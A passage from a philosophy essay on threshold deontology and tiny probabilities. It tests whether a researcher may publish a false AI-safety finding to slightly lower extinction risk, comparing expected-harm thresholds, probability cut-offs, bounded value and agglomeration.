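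The third model estimates the effect of people who already work in the field. It assumes that 350 people together lower the risk by ten percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The average reduction per person is then 286 in a million, but the median is only 31. Someone with no idea how good she will be might reasonably use the average. But a researcher who has published for ten years has better evidence of her own effect, and for most researchers it would point to a number well below the average.

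An average also overstates what one more person adds. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, another forum post, starts with a 10% chance that the whole field averts disaster in the scenarios where its work could matter, and divides this by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the last few people to join add less than the average. The post's author agreed and added a correction. Under the model with diminishing returns, the first 350 people each add an average of about 290 in a million to the chance of success, but the next person adds only 49 in a million.

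The effect of money is harder to assess. The post on microdooms multiplies 8,000 lives by $5,000, roughly what the most effective global health charities spend to save a life, and concludes that averting one microdoom is worth $40 million. A donor might be willing to pay that much, but the calculation doesn't show how far $40 million would lower the risk.

All of these estimates assume a total effect for the field and then divide it among the people in it. Nobody has measured that total. If the field has achieved nothing, or has made things worse, the same is true of the average person in it, however one divides the total.

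The researcher can at least compare her own figure with these estimates. If a career produces forty equally important papers and lowers the risk by between 10 and 49 in a million, each paper lowers it by between 0.25 and 1.2 in a million. Her one in a million is therefore near the top of the range for an ordinary paper. She might reply that her finding would be unusually alarming. But another comment on the microdooms post points out that most papers have very little influence and a few have an enormous amount, so an equal split already overstates a typical paper's effect.

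The same commenter says that research matters less if someone else would soon have produced it anyway. A false finding avoids this problem, because nobody else would discover it. But nobody will be able to replicate her result either, and the more alarming it is, the more people will try.

### Where the break-even point lies

On the expected-harm reading, an act can be justified only if Δp is at least W/N, where W is the act's harm threshold and N is the number of lives at stake. The table gives this break-even Δp for the false report, with a threshold of 100 lives, and for a stylised case in which an agent is certain to kill one person.

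| Wrong and threshold | Counting 8.2 billion people now alive | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| False report, 100 lives | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| One killing, k = 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 10¹³ |
| One killing, k = 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 10¹⁰ |

The second row is hard to believe. If lowering the risk by one in 8.2 million is enough to justify killing one person, then lowering it by one in a million is enough to justify killing eight. You could take this as a reason to raise k. With k at a million, an agent would need to lower the risk by about 122 in a million, more than twice the larger estimate for someone starting a career in AI safety. But that k would also make it wrong to kill one person even if doing so were certain to save 900,000, and many threshold deontologists think that saving a city is enough to justify a killing.

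The last column uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lives of about a century each. On that basis, Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Since 10¹⁶ is about 1.2 million times the number of people now alive, using it lowers every break-even Δp by that factor. With k = 1,000, the threshold for one killing falls to 10⁻¹³, and a Δp of one in a million would permit ten million killings, so the constraint would give people little protection.

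Threshold deontologists who, like Moore, give special weight to averting horrors have a reason to resist using Bostrom's number. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so it is far from clear that extinction harms them. A consequentialist who wants as much happiness as possible cannot appeal to this reason.

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives also depends on humanity surviving every later danger, from AI and everything else, for a billion years, whereas delaying a catastrophe by a century may be enough to save the people now alive. If the researcher's lie only gets humanity through one bad decade, it may save everyone now alive but contribute very little to the distant future.

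### When the paper might make things worse

The calculation so far assumes that if the paper has any effect, it helps. Suppose instead that it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is

0.51 × 8,200 − 0.49 × 8,200 = 164.

This is a fiftieth of the original figure. It still exceeds the threshold of 100, but if the chance of helping falls from 51% to 50.5%, the expected number of lives saved drops to 82 and she is not permitted to publish. Even at 51%, she is not permitted to publish if a backfire would do 5% more harm than success would do good, because the expected number of lives saved is then about −37.

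Even honest safety work can backfire, so these odds may not be too pessimistic for someone trying to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research. By 2040, a more powerful system evades the technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have acted in time.

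Grossi worries about failed attempts to ban AI research. One could argue that accidents at nuclear power stations led people to stop funding reactor research, which delayed safer designs and left old ones in use. Similarly, if governments tried to ban AI research and someone built a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date. A false finding that created pressure for a ban would carry this risk too.

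Commenters on the career post suggest that safety work could also do harm by giving decision-makers a false sense of security or by interesting people in building the technology they were supposed to fear. One commenter cites Michael Nielsen's suggestion that worry about AI helped bring about the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. These possibilities show that meaning to help is poor evidence that one will help, though they don't show that safety work does more harm than good.

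A false finding also sends people after a danger that doesn't exist. Engineers who spend six months fixing an imaginary fault have six months less to fix real ones. Once they believe they have fixed it, they may release the system with more confidence than if the researcher had never published.

The fraud would also do damage if someone discovered it. Developers who want to ignore safety research would have a good reason to do so, and they might dismiss honest warnings too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone exposes her, and that the whole field then loses a thousandth of its influence. In the third career model, the field lowers the risk by ten percentage points, so this loss would raise the risk by 100 in a million. A 1% chance of that is an expected increase of one in a million, which cancels the benefit she hoped for.

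A researcher who believes that safety work matters a great deal must also believe that discrediting it would do a great deal of harm, even if the field's work lowers the risk by less than ten points. She has to use the same estimate of the field's influence when she weighs the benefit of her lie against the harm of a scandal. A 1% chance of exposure also seems low for a surprising result that nobody else will be able to reproduce.

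### Numbers the evidence does not support

The researcher's lie meets its threshold at a 51% chance of helping but not at 50.5%, and no evidence she could have would distinguish the two. She might more honestly use imprecise probabilities, which represent what she knows as a range instead of a single number. If her evidence fits any chance of helping from 45% to 60%, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from −820 to 1,640.

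A threshold deontologist could use the middle of this range, 52.5%, at which the lie saves 410 expected lives, enough to justify it. But the evidence doesn't support the middle any more than the ends, and Grossi's calculations show that dividing the possibilities differently can easily move it.

Another option is to let her break a constraint only if the act meets the constraint's threshold at every probability in the range. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to lie, which fits the idea that the constraint holds unless something defeats it. It forbids her to publish, since at the bottom of the range the lie leads to more deaths. It would still allow a lie to a murderer at the door, because nobody seriously thinks that telling him where his victim is hiding is as likely to save the victim as lying.

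This rule can be too strict, however. Suppose an act would save between 50 and ten million expected lives, depending on which reasonable probability one uses, and the threshold for permitting it is 100. The rule forbids the act because the lowest estimate falls short. A deontologist might prefer to let a very large upside make up for a small shortfall, but then she has to say how large the upside must be, which requires weighing numbers she has admitted she doesn't have.

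Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we can't tell whether the overall consequences of an act will be good or bad. Sometimes we can ignore it. A lie to the murderer might delay him at a crossing and so change who meets whom, and eventually who is born, but we have no reason to expect those effects to be worse than the effects of telling the truth. The researcher, by contrast, has specific reasons to expect her paper to help and specific reasons to expect it to do harm, and no good way of weighing them against each other.

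*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* answers a similar worry by pointing out that extinction is fairly clearly bad, and that any side effects of safety work would have to be very bad to outweigh a real chance of preventing it. This works for side effects such as wasted money, but not for the possibility that the work makes extinction more likely. The same lives are then at stake whether the work succeeds or backfires, so replacing 8.2 billion lives with 10¹⁶ increases the harm of a backfire exactly as much as the benefit of success.

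### Compared with what?

Comparing the lie with doing nothing, instead of with the best thing the researcher could do without lying, could badly overstate the lie's benefit. Suppose the false paper would lower the risk by one in a million, and an honest paper on a real but less dramatic problem would lower it by 0.8 in a million. Compared with silence, the lie would save 8,200 expected lives, but the honest paper would save 6,560, so the lie adds only 1,640. If the honest paper would do 99% as much good as the false one, the lie adds only 82 and falls below its threshold.

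This comparison follows from threshold deontology, under which a catastrophe can excuse a wrong only if the wrong is needed to avert it. So the expected lives she could save without lying give her no reason to lie.

The alternative also has to be permissible. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, imagines a regulator who wants a ban on dangerous AI and thinks that only an accident would win enough support for one, so he enforces safety rules loosely and hopes for an accident. Vredenburgh objects that the regulator seems to be using the people it harms as a mere means to protect others. Even if his plan would lower the risk more than anything the researcher could do, her lie should not be judged against it. Comparing her lie with a more effective wrong would make it look pointless without showing whether she needed to do wrong at all. Cappelen and colleagues, whose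 discussion of accidents prompted the example, say that they never proposed causing any. They want people to be ready to push for a ban if an accident happens, which the researcher could do without deceiving anyone.

In 2026 she could also have taken honest evidence to governments, which was a lawful way to make developers more careful. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models that the AI company Anthropic had already released. Officials deciding whether to restrict a system need evidence about whether it is dangerous, and a researcher with a true finding can provide it.

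She might answer that she could publish the false paper and then spend the rest of her career advising governments honestly. The best alternative is then the same career without the false paper, and she has to count what exposure would do to her honest work. Suppose her remaining work would lower the risk by ten in a million, the lowest of the published estimates for a new career, and the fraud has a 10% chance of coming out early and ending her career. The expected loss is one in a million, as much as the false paper was supposed to gain. If her remaining work would lower the risk by 49 in a million, the expected loss is nearly five times the gain. A researcher about to retire has less good work left to lose, but a scandal would do just as much damage to her colleagues.

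## Whether very small chances count toward the threshold

The researcher's estimate of Δp is so rough that one might refuse to act on it for that reason alone. To test whether a small chance is a problem in itself, we need a case where the chance is known exactly. Suppose, in a case we can call Draw, that a machine is about to draw one of a million numbered balls at random. If it draws number 1, a device will kill everyone on Earth. You can disconnect the device beforehand, but only by killing an innocent bystander. Killing him lowers the chance of extinction by exactly one in a million and saves an expected 8,000 lives, which is eight times the working threshold of k = 1,000.

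On the expected-harm reading, you may kill him, although the machine would almost certainly have drawn another ball.

If there is no limit to the number of lives at stake, the chance can be smaller still. Suppose a stranger asks you to kill the bystander and promises that, if you do, he will use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. With k at 1,000, you may kill for him if there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. If you think the chance is lower than that, he can promise to save more people. This case is a variant of Nick Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, in which the stranger only wants money. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), he offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in return.

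Fanaticism is the thesis that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good can outweigh any sure good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an arbitrarily small chance of a bad enough outcome can be worse than any sure harm. Anyone who maximises expected value is a fanatic if there is no limit to how much value could be at stake. A threshold deontologist doesn't have to maximise anything, so she may be free to refuse the stranger. But if she measures the threshold by expected harm, she must accept that killing for him is permissible. Her constraint would then permit killing one person for any chance, however small, of saving enough people, even though it forbids killing one to save 999 for certain.

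In practice, there may be too few people for a threshold deontologist to offset a very small chance with a larger number of lives at stake, at least if she counts only people now alive. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, observe that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are "reckless" about creating good lives. A threshold deontologist can follow Moore and leave those lives out, but she still has to decide what to do in Draw.

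### Why one might accept it

The best argument for letting slim chances count starts from what each person would want. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, you can either benefit one of *n* people, chosen at random, or take a one-in-*n* chance of benefiting all of them slightly more. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would gain more if the gamble paid off, so the gamble is better for everyone. Since *n* can be as large as you like, you ought to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

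We can turn this into an argument about constraints. Suppose a poison will kill 1,000 people, picked at random from the world's eight billion, and there is a one-in-seven-million chance that a device will kill everyone. You could remove either threat, but not both, by killing a bystander. Each person has a one-in-eight-million chance of dying from the poison and a one-in-seven-million chance of dying from the device, so everyone else would want you to stop the device. The bystander dies whichever threat you remove. If saving 1,000 people for certain justifies killing him, it is hard to see how it could be wrong to kill him for something that everyone else prefers.

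The encyclopedia's argument assumes that a prospect which is better for each person is better overall, that it makes no difference which person receives a benefit, and that betterness is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. These three premises are hard to deny, but they establish only a weak form of fanaticism. Someone who cares about average welfare, and thinks there is a limit to how well a life can go, can accept all three without being a fanatic in the full sense. The argument about the bystander also needs the premise, which a threshold deontologist can question, that if one prospect justifies killing someone, any better prospect does too.

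Another argument relies on separability, the principle that when we compare two acts we may ignore people whom neither act affects. If each extra life saved counts for less as the total rises, the value of saving a village could depend on how many people are alive in some distant galaxy. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* includes this kind of dependence on far-off events among the things that opponents of fanaticism must accept.

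He also argues that they must reject either transitivity or a weak principle about trade-offs. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates this with a series of bets. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 is far better than saving one life for certain. Saving the square of ten billion lives with probability 0.999998 seems better again. If saving enough extra lives can always make up for a slightly lower chance, and if betterness is transitive, then some bet with as small a chance as we like is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion without giving up transitivity, we have to accept that at some step no increase in the number of lives could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

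In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three principles. These are that betterness never runs in a circle, that any outcome could be made better or worse, and a minimal rule against choosing dominated options. He does not claim to have shown that fanaticism is true, because even a weak version of it needs more contentious premises.

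Fanatics have serious problems of their own. Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and then saves 2 people if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg game with lives in place of money. On the expected-harm reading, you could kill a million people for a single play, although three times out of four the game would save no more than four. A fanatic has to think that playing the game is better than any result it could have, since every result is finite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, people who value gambles in this way will sometimes pay to *avoid* information, and will make series of choices that are certain to turn out worse than another series they could have chosen. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports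 a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that, on reasonable assumptions, anyone with unbounded utilities will accept sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Accepting fanaticism and rejecting it both lead to paradoxes, so a threshold deontologist can't decide between them by looking for the side without any. She can reasonably look for a way to block fanaticism, provided she is prepared to accept the paradoxes that follow from rejecting it.

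### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

One way to handle very small chances is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some cut-off and share out its probability among the other outcomes. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists these figures and adds that the philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested one in two quadrillion. Monton derived his figure from the $50 he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, and he allows that other people's cut-offs may reasonably differ.

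Buffon's cut-off is 200 billion times Monton's, and the researcher's one-in-a-million chance lies between them. That chance is small enough to ignore under Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, but not under Monton's. If a cut-off is to decide whether she may lie, she needs a reason to prefer one of these figures.

It also matters which probability we compare with the cut-off. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% if she tells the truth and 4.9999% if she lies. Neither chance is nearly small enough to ignore, so the simple rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, still counts the difference between them, and the lie saves an expected 8,000 lives. In Draw, by contrast, the chance of extinction is only one in a million even if you do nothing. Under Buffon's cut-off you ignore it, so you may not kill the bystander. But if humanity also faced an unrelated 5% chance of extinction, you could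 no longer ignore extinction, so you may kill him. It is absurd for an unrelated danger to make this difference.

To make the rule apply to the researcher, we have to ignore unlikely *states of the world* instead. Kosonen distinguishes three states: extinction happens whatever you do, extinction is avoided whatever you do, or your act decides whether it happens. If the last is improbable enough, you ignore it. She calls this state discounting. It stops the researcher from lying if the cut-off is above one in a million, because the researcher then ignores the only state in which her lie could help.

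Like Lee-Stronach's cut-off, either version gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. Boris's would kill 100 people, while Doris's would hit one of two equally likely buildings and kill either 99 or 101. If the cut-off is 0.3%, Boris may not test his missile but Doris may test hers, because she ignores both of her possible disasters, which have a 0.2% chance each. With enough buildings of different sizes, a commander could ignore a malfunction that was almost certain.

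Barrington also objects that someone who ignores every risk below 0.3% has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a million to a risk of 0.2%, or to care whether the missile would kill a hundred people or a hundred thousand. And because Doris has set the chance of a malfunction at zero, she should be willing to bet any amount, at any odds, that her missile will work.

Cut-offs also expose people to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them with less than they could have kept for free. Suppose you ignore chances below one in 10,000. You own a ticket that becomes worthless if a coin lands tails, but gives you a one-in-6,000 chance of a million dollars if it lands heads. Before the toss, your chance of the million is one in 12,000, so you treat the ticket as worthless and pay a penny to exchange it for one that pays ten dollars on heads. If the coin lands heads, the first ticket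 now has a one-in-6,000 chance of winning, which you don't ignore, so you pay another penny to get it back. You have then spent two pennies to end up with the ticket you started with. If the coin lands tails, you have spent one penny for nothing. You could avoid this by deciding beforehand not to swap back, but after heads you would then have to keep a ticket you thought worse. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid the problem, but still thinks that money pumps of this sort are a difficult challenge for people who ignore small chances.

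Kosonen thinks the most promising version is tail discounting. You list the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extreme ends of the list if they are improbable enough. How finely you divide up the outcomes doesn't matter, and you never choose a dominated option, although you can still lose money to a money pump. But tail discounting doesn't stop the researcher. Kosonen thinks there is a real chance that the future will contain enough suffering to be worse than extinction. If there is, extinction isn't at either end of the list. Even if extinction is the worst outcome, a 5% chance of it is too large to ignore, so lowering that chance by one in a million counts in full. The version that would stop the researcher is state discounting, which Kosonen thinks has worse problems.

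Kosonen also argues that people who ignore small chances can still have good reason to work on preventing extinction. The strongest objection she considers is the "No Difference Argument", which says that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to count. She concedes that for many of us this chance may well be below a reasonable cut-off. She replies by imagining an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Launching one costs a little. If everyone who controls a system ignores the tiny chance that it will make the difference, nobody launches and the asteroid hits, although the systems together would probably have stopped it. State discounters must either accept this outcome or find some way to take account of what other people can do. If they take account of it here, she says, they should also take account of what everyone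 working to prevent extinction can do together.

*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about her paper, gives her estimates that spending $10,000 on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in ten billion, and that spending $1 billion would lower it by at least one in 100,000. These figures are meant to be conservative, since they assume that AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that chance. One in 100,000 is above Condorcet's cut-off but only a tenth of Buffon's.

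This reply leaves the researcher's own Δp unchanged and appeals instead to the effect of a joint effort, but it is hard to say which joint effort her lie would belong to. It can't be the honest work of the whole field, because a faked result isn't part of that. If it is many researchers faking results, they would probably destroy the field's influence, and their combined effect could easily be harmful. More basically, a commenter on the summary asks why someone who controls only her own choice should care about a collective probability at all. Kosonen gives people a reason to contribute even when their own contribution is small, but no reason to think that lying is a permissible way to contribute.

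### Rounding down for lack of evidence

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thinks a better reason to ignore some small chances is that we often have no idea what they are. At a well-run casino, you know that a roulette ball has one chance in 38 of landing on 12. But nobody has a model of the world in which one mugger in a billion tells the truth about having magical powers. If you put the chance at one in a billion, you just mean that you can imagine a few far-fetched stories in which he does.

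Rethink Priorities compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which lets you tell that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If your evidence about a chance fits anything from zero to one in 900 million, you may treat it as zero, because you can't tell the two apart. Monton, who calls such probabilities "amorphous", argues similarly that if a second mugger might come along with a better offer, the right response to the first depends on comparing two tiny chances that nobody can estimate. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalls being afraid as a child that he might accidentally break an atom by moving and set off a nuclear explosion. He says that ignoring tiny probabilities saved him a lot of effort trying to keep still.

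This makes the cut-off less arbitrary, since it depends on how good your evidence is. It also avoids the odd idea that the rules of rational choice change at a particular probability. You should still do whatever is best in expectation, but below a certain point you can't tell what that is. Some arbitrariness remains, because you have to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Rethink Priorities claims only to have made progress.

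Rounding down to zero can also be reckless. Suppose an anti-asteroid missile has somewhere between no chance and one chance in 900 million of saving everyone, and the higher chances in that range would justify its price. Rethink Priorities thinks you should round up, because if that's a mistake, you have only wasted the price of a missile, while wrongly rounding down could let everyone die. If terrorists might also steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid *towards* Earth, mistakes in either direction could be catastrophic, and it is more reasonable to ignore all of these remote possibilities.

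The researcher is in the second situation, because her paper could backfire. She is also risking more than money, since if she rounds up wrongly, she has deceived a whole field for nothing. So she has a good reason to treat her Δp as zero, but that reason has little to do with its size. She should hesitate just as much if she were equally unsure whether a paper would lower the chance of extinction by 1% or raise it by 1%. And in Draw, where you know that Δp is exactly one in a million, you have nothing to round down.

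### A ceiling on the value of saving lives

The other standard way to block fanaticism is to limit how valuable an outcome can be. A person's thousandth million dollars benefits her less than her first, so it is reasonable to think that the utility of money has a finite upper limit. If the same were true of saving lives, a small enough chance of doing so would never be worth much, however many people it might save.

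Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), use orthodox expected utility theory to answer the charge that absolutists cannot cope with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits them, and D. Black in a 2020 paper, with the idea of a ceiling on the value of saving lives. Suppose that saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no rescue can justify a certain killing, but a certain and large enough rescue can justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. Unlike Lee-Stronach's lexical view, this approach needs neither a ranking of separate values nor a rule for ignoring small chances.

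A one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is then worth at most

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001.

The weight against taking a risk *p* of killing an innocent person is 1,000 × *p*, so this chance can justify a risk of at most 0.0001/1,000, or one in ten million. On the expected-harm reading with k = 1,000, the same chance would justify eight certain killings.

These numbers suit an absolutist. A threshold deontologist thinks that saving enough people *does* justify a killing, so her ceiling must be higher than the weight of a killing. If the ceiling is B and the wrong has weight W, then even with unlimited lives at stake the act can be justified only if

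Δp × B > W, that is, Δp > W/B.

So if the value of saving lives has an upper limit, the chance of saving them must reach some minimum probability to justify breaking a constraint, and that minimum is higher for worse wrongs. In the table, a killing counts as −1,000 and the false report as −100.

| Ceiling on the value of lives saved | Floor for a killing | Floor for the false report |
|---|---|---|
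| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

This is more attractive than a floor chosen by hand, and it avoids a sudden jump, because a chance just above the floor justifies the act only if the act might save an enormous number of people. But whether the researcher may publish then depends on the ceiling. She may if the ceiling is well above 100 million, but not if it is lower, and the theory doesn't specify where to set it.

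A ceiling on the value of saving lives leads to bad choices when very large numbers of people are at stake. One simple formula for the value of saving *n* lives is B × n/(B + n), which gives the first few lives a value of about 1 each and approaches B as *n* rises. With B at 10,000, saving a million people is worth about 9,901 and saving eight billion is worth almost exactly 10,000. Suppose you can have either a 50% chance of saving a million people or a 49.5% chance of saving all eight billion. The first is worth 4,950.5 and the second 4,950.0, so you should choose the first, even though the second could save 8,000 times as many people and its probability is only half a percentage point lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Beckstead and Thomas, says that under any bounded theory there is a point at which it is better to save some number of people with probability *p* than any number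 at all with probability 0.99*p*.

The problem is worse for losses. If deaths have a floor of −10,000 and follow the same formula, the certain death of a million people counts as −9,901, and a 99% chance that everyone dies counts as −9,900. The formula therefore implies that you should accept a 99% chance of human extinction to avoid losing a million people for certain. Raising B would make the problem arise only at larger numbers, but it would also lower the probability floors that made the ceiling attractive.

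The ceiling is also hard to explain. Money does less for someone the more she has, but it is hard to see, especially from C's point of view, why saving C's life should count for less because you have already saved A and B, which is the encyclopedia's example. Kosonen shows that bounded theories, combined with the view that each person's welfare adds to the total, sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. With the ceiling B still at 10,000, suppose a million people are about to die. You can save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1.1-in-a-million chance of saving them all. Everyone has a better chance of living if you take the gamble. But the gamble is worth only about 0.011 and saving one person is worth about 1, so under the theory you should save the one.

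### A floor that applies only to wrongs

These remedies are general theories about how to value gambles, and none was designed for constraints. Most of their worst results come from cases in which nobody has to be wronged. A threshold deontologist could agree with the fanatic about those cases. She could prefer a 49.5% chance of saving everyone to a 50% chance of saving a million, launch the missile at the asteroid, and still refuse to kill the bystander in Draw. She would say that a remote chance of doing good is a reason to act, but not the kind that can justify killing somebody.

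She needs to explain why not. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, thinks it would be very implausible to refuse to save many lives solely because there was a 1% chance of breaking a constraint. Yet knowingly breaking one is terrible. He guesses that constraints forbid setting one's will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life. Someone who is very likely to kill an innocent person sets her will against that good, but someone who runs a small risk of doing so does not. In Draw, you know that you are going to kill the bystander. The one-in-a-million chance affects what you hope to achieve, but not your attitude to his life. This resembles Tenenbaum's view that someone with a remote chance of success can act only in the hope of averting a disaster.

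But Pruss's suggestion doesn't distinguish Draw from a case in which killing the bystander is certain to save the world. Your will is set against his life just as much in that case, yet a threshold deontologist thinks you may kill him. She needs to explain why the certainty of saving the world can outweigh setting your will against his life when a slim chance of saving it can't.

A better candidate comes from the idea that some interests are too small to compete with others. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* discusses a choice between saving one person's life and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Many people think you should save the life however many headaches there are. A person would have a duty to put up with a headache if that were the only way to save a stranger, so her interest in avoiding it is irrelevant to the stranger's claim, and irrelevant interests can't be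 added together to outweigh that claim. But nobody has to give up both legs to save a stranger, so sparing enough people that loss could outweigh saving a life.

Lazar is writing about whom to rescue, but a threshold deontologist could use the same test. In Draw, each of eight billion people would gain a one-in-a-million reduction in her risk of death. Each would surely have a duty to accept that much extra risk to save the bystander's life, since people take comparable risks for much less. If so, no one's interest in the reduction is relevant to the bystander's claim not to be killed. This gives a reason to set a probability floor at the largest risk of death that a person must accept to save a stranger, which is perhaps one in 10,000 or higher.

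The test has difficulty with the poison that kills 1,000 people at random. Each person's risk of being a victim is only one in eight million beforehand, so by this test you could not kill someone to save the 1,000. A defender of the test would have to count the interests of the people who will in fact die, instead of everyone's small risk beforehand. But in Draw, everyone will in fact die if the machine picks ball number 1, and the defender would have to explain why that doesn't count in the same way.

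Threshold deontologists count small risks of *doing* harm in full, and would condemn a company that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million for profit. Anyone who proposes a floor must also explain why a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is too small to justify a killing, if the same chance of causing it is enough to condemn the company.

She can answer that small chances always count as reasons. They count against the company, which has only its profits to weigh against them. They also count in favour of killing the bystander, but he has a claim not to be killed, which only a special kind of reason can defeat. This answer is consistent, and deontologists already hold something similar, that the good of saving five patients is a real reason but doesn't justify killing one.

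However, the floor can't simply be a minimum for Δp. Suppose an engineer is driving to repair an asteroid detector, and the repair has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. The drive has one chance in ten million of killing a pedestrian. If no chance below one in 10,000 could justify any risk of breaking a constraint, she would have to stay at home, which is the absolutist's paralysis again. A better floor compares the chance of success with the chance of doing wrong. If *p* is the probability that an act breaks the constraint, the rule would be

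Δp ≥ f × p.

If f is one in 10,000, the engineer may go, because her chance of saving the world is ten times her chance of killing someone. But you may not kill the bystander in Draw, because he would certainly die and your Δp is only one in a million.

This version also avoids an inconsistency like the one in the money pump. Suppose you plan to kill someone only if a coin lands heads, and that killing him would then have a one-in-6,000 chance of saving everyone. Before the toss, Δp is one in 12,000 and *p* is one half, so the ratio is one in 6,000. The ratio is the same after the coin lands heads, so the plan passes the floor both times. The result also doesn't depend on how we divide up the possible disasters, as long as we add together every possibility in which the act would avert enough harm to meet the threshold.

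Like any probability floor, the rule still has a sharp cutoff, and the fall in support from 84% to 40% in Ryazanov and colleagues' experiment doesn't show where that cutoff should be.

Such a floor is also much easier to defend for killing than for lying. By Lazar's test, a one-in-a-million risk of death may be too small to weigh against a bystander's claim to his life, but a reader's claim not to be misled by a paper is far weaker. Most readers couldn't reasonably insist that other people run even a small extra risk of death to spare them a false belief about AI systems. Suppose the researcher had carelessly released software that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, and could get people to delete it only by lying to them. A floor above one in a million would require her to leave the danger in place, with its 8,000 expected deaths, although nobody would have let her create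 it for any amount of money. A deontologist could say that she has a special duty to undo harm she has caused. But if a stranger had released the software, and she could be equally sure of the lie's effects, it would still be hard to tell her that the chance was too small to count.

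## Adding up small chances across acts, agents and beneficiaries

A rule that gives small chances no weight can forbid one act but permit a great many acts just like it. Suppose the machine in Draw holds a million balls, 20,000 of them marked, and everyone on Earth will die if it draws a marked one. You can swap a marked ball for a blank one, but only by killing an innocent bystander, and there are 20,000 bystanders. Each killing lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If no chance below 1% can justify a killing, you may not kill any one of these people, but you may kill all 20,000, because together the killings lower the chance of extinction from 2% to zero.

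This is the agglomeration problem for chances of averting harm. With the two skiers, a risk threshold permitted each shot alone but forbade the two together. A probability floor can forbid each act alone but permit them together, which violates the principle that Huemer calls "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right". People who want a floor mostly want it to protect the bystander, but here it stops protecting him if enough others are killed too for the combined chance of averting harm to reach the floor.

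A threshold set at a fixed total of lives has the same fault. Suppose you may break a constraint whenever the expected saving reaches 1,000 lives, however many times you break it. With 8.2 billion people alive, an act that kills one person and lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 82 expected lives, which is too few to permit it. But a thousand such acts together save 82,000, so the threshold permits all of them.

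A ratio threshold avoids this, because the amount of good required grows with the number of wrongs. With k at 1,000, one of these killings saves 82 expected lives per victim, and a thousand of them save 82,000 for a thousand victims, which is still 82 each. In general, if every act in a series falls short, so that

Δp₁ × N < k × V₁, Δp₂ × N < k × V₂, and so on,

then adding up the inequalities gives

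(Δp₁ + Δp₂ + …) × N < k × (V₁ + V₂ + …),

so the whole series falls short too. By the same reasoning, if every act meets the threshold, so does the series. In the case of the marked balls, the ratio is 8,200 to 1 whether you kill one bystander or 20,000. Many people will dislike being told that they may kill in either case, but at least the answer doesn't change with the size of the massacre.

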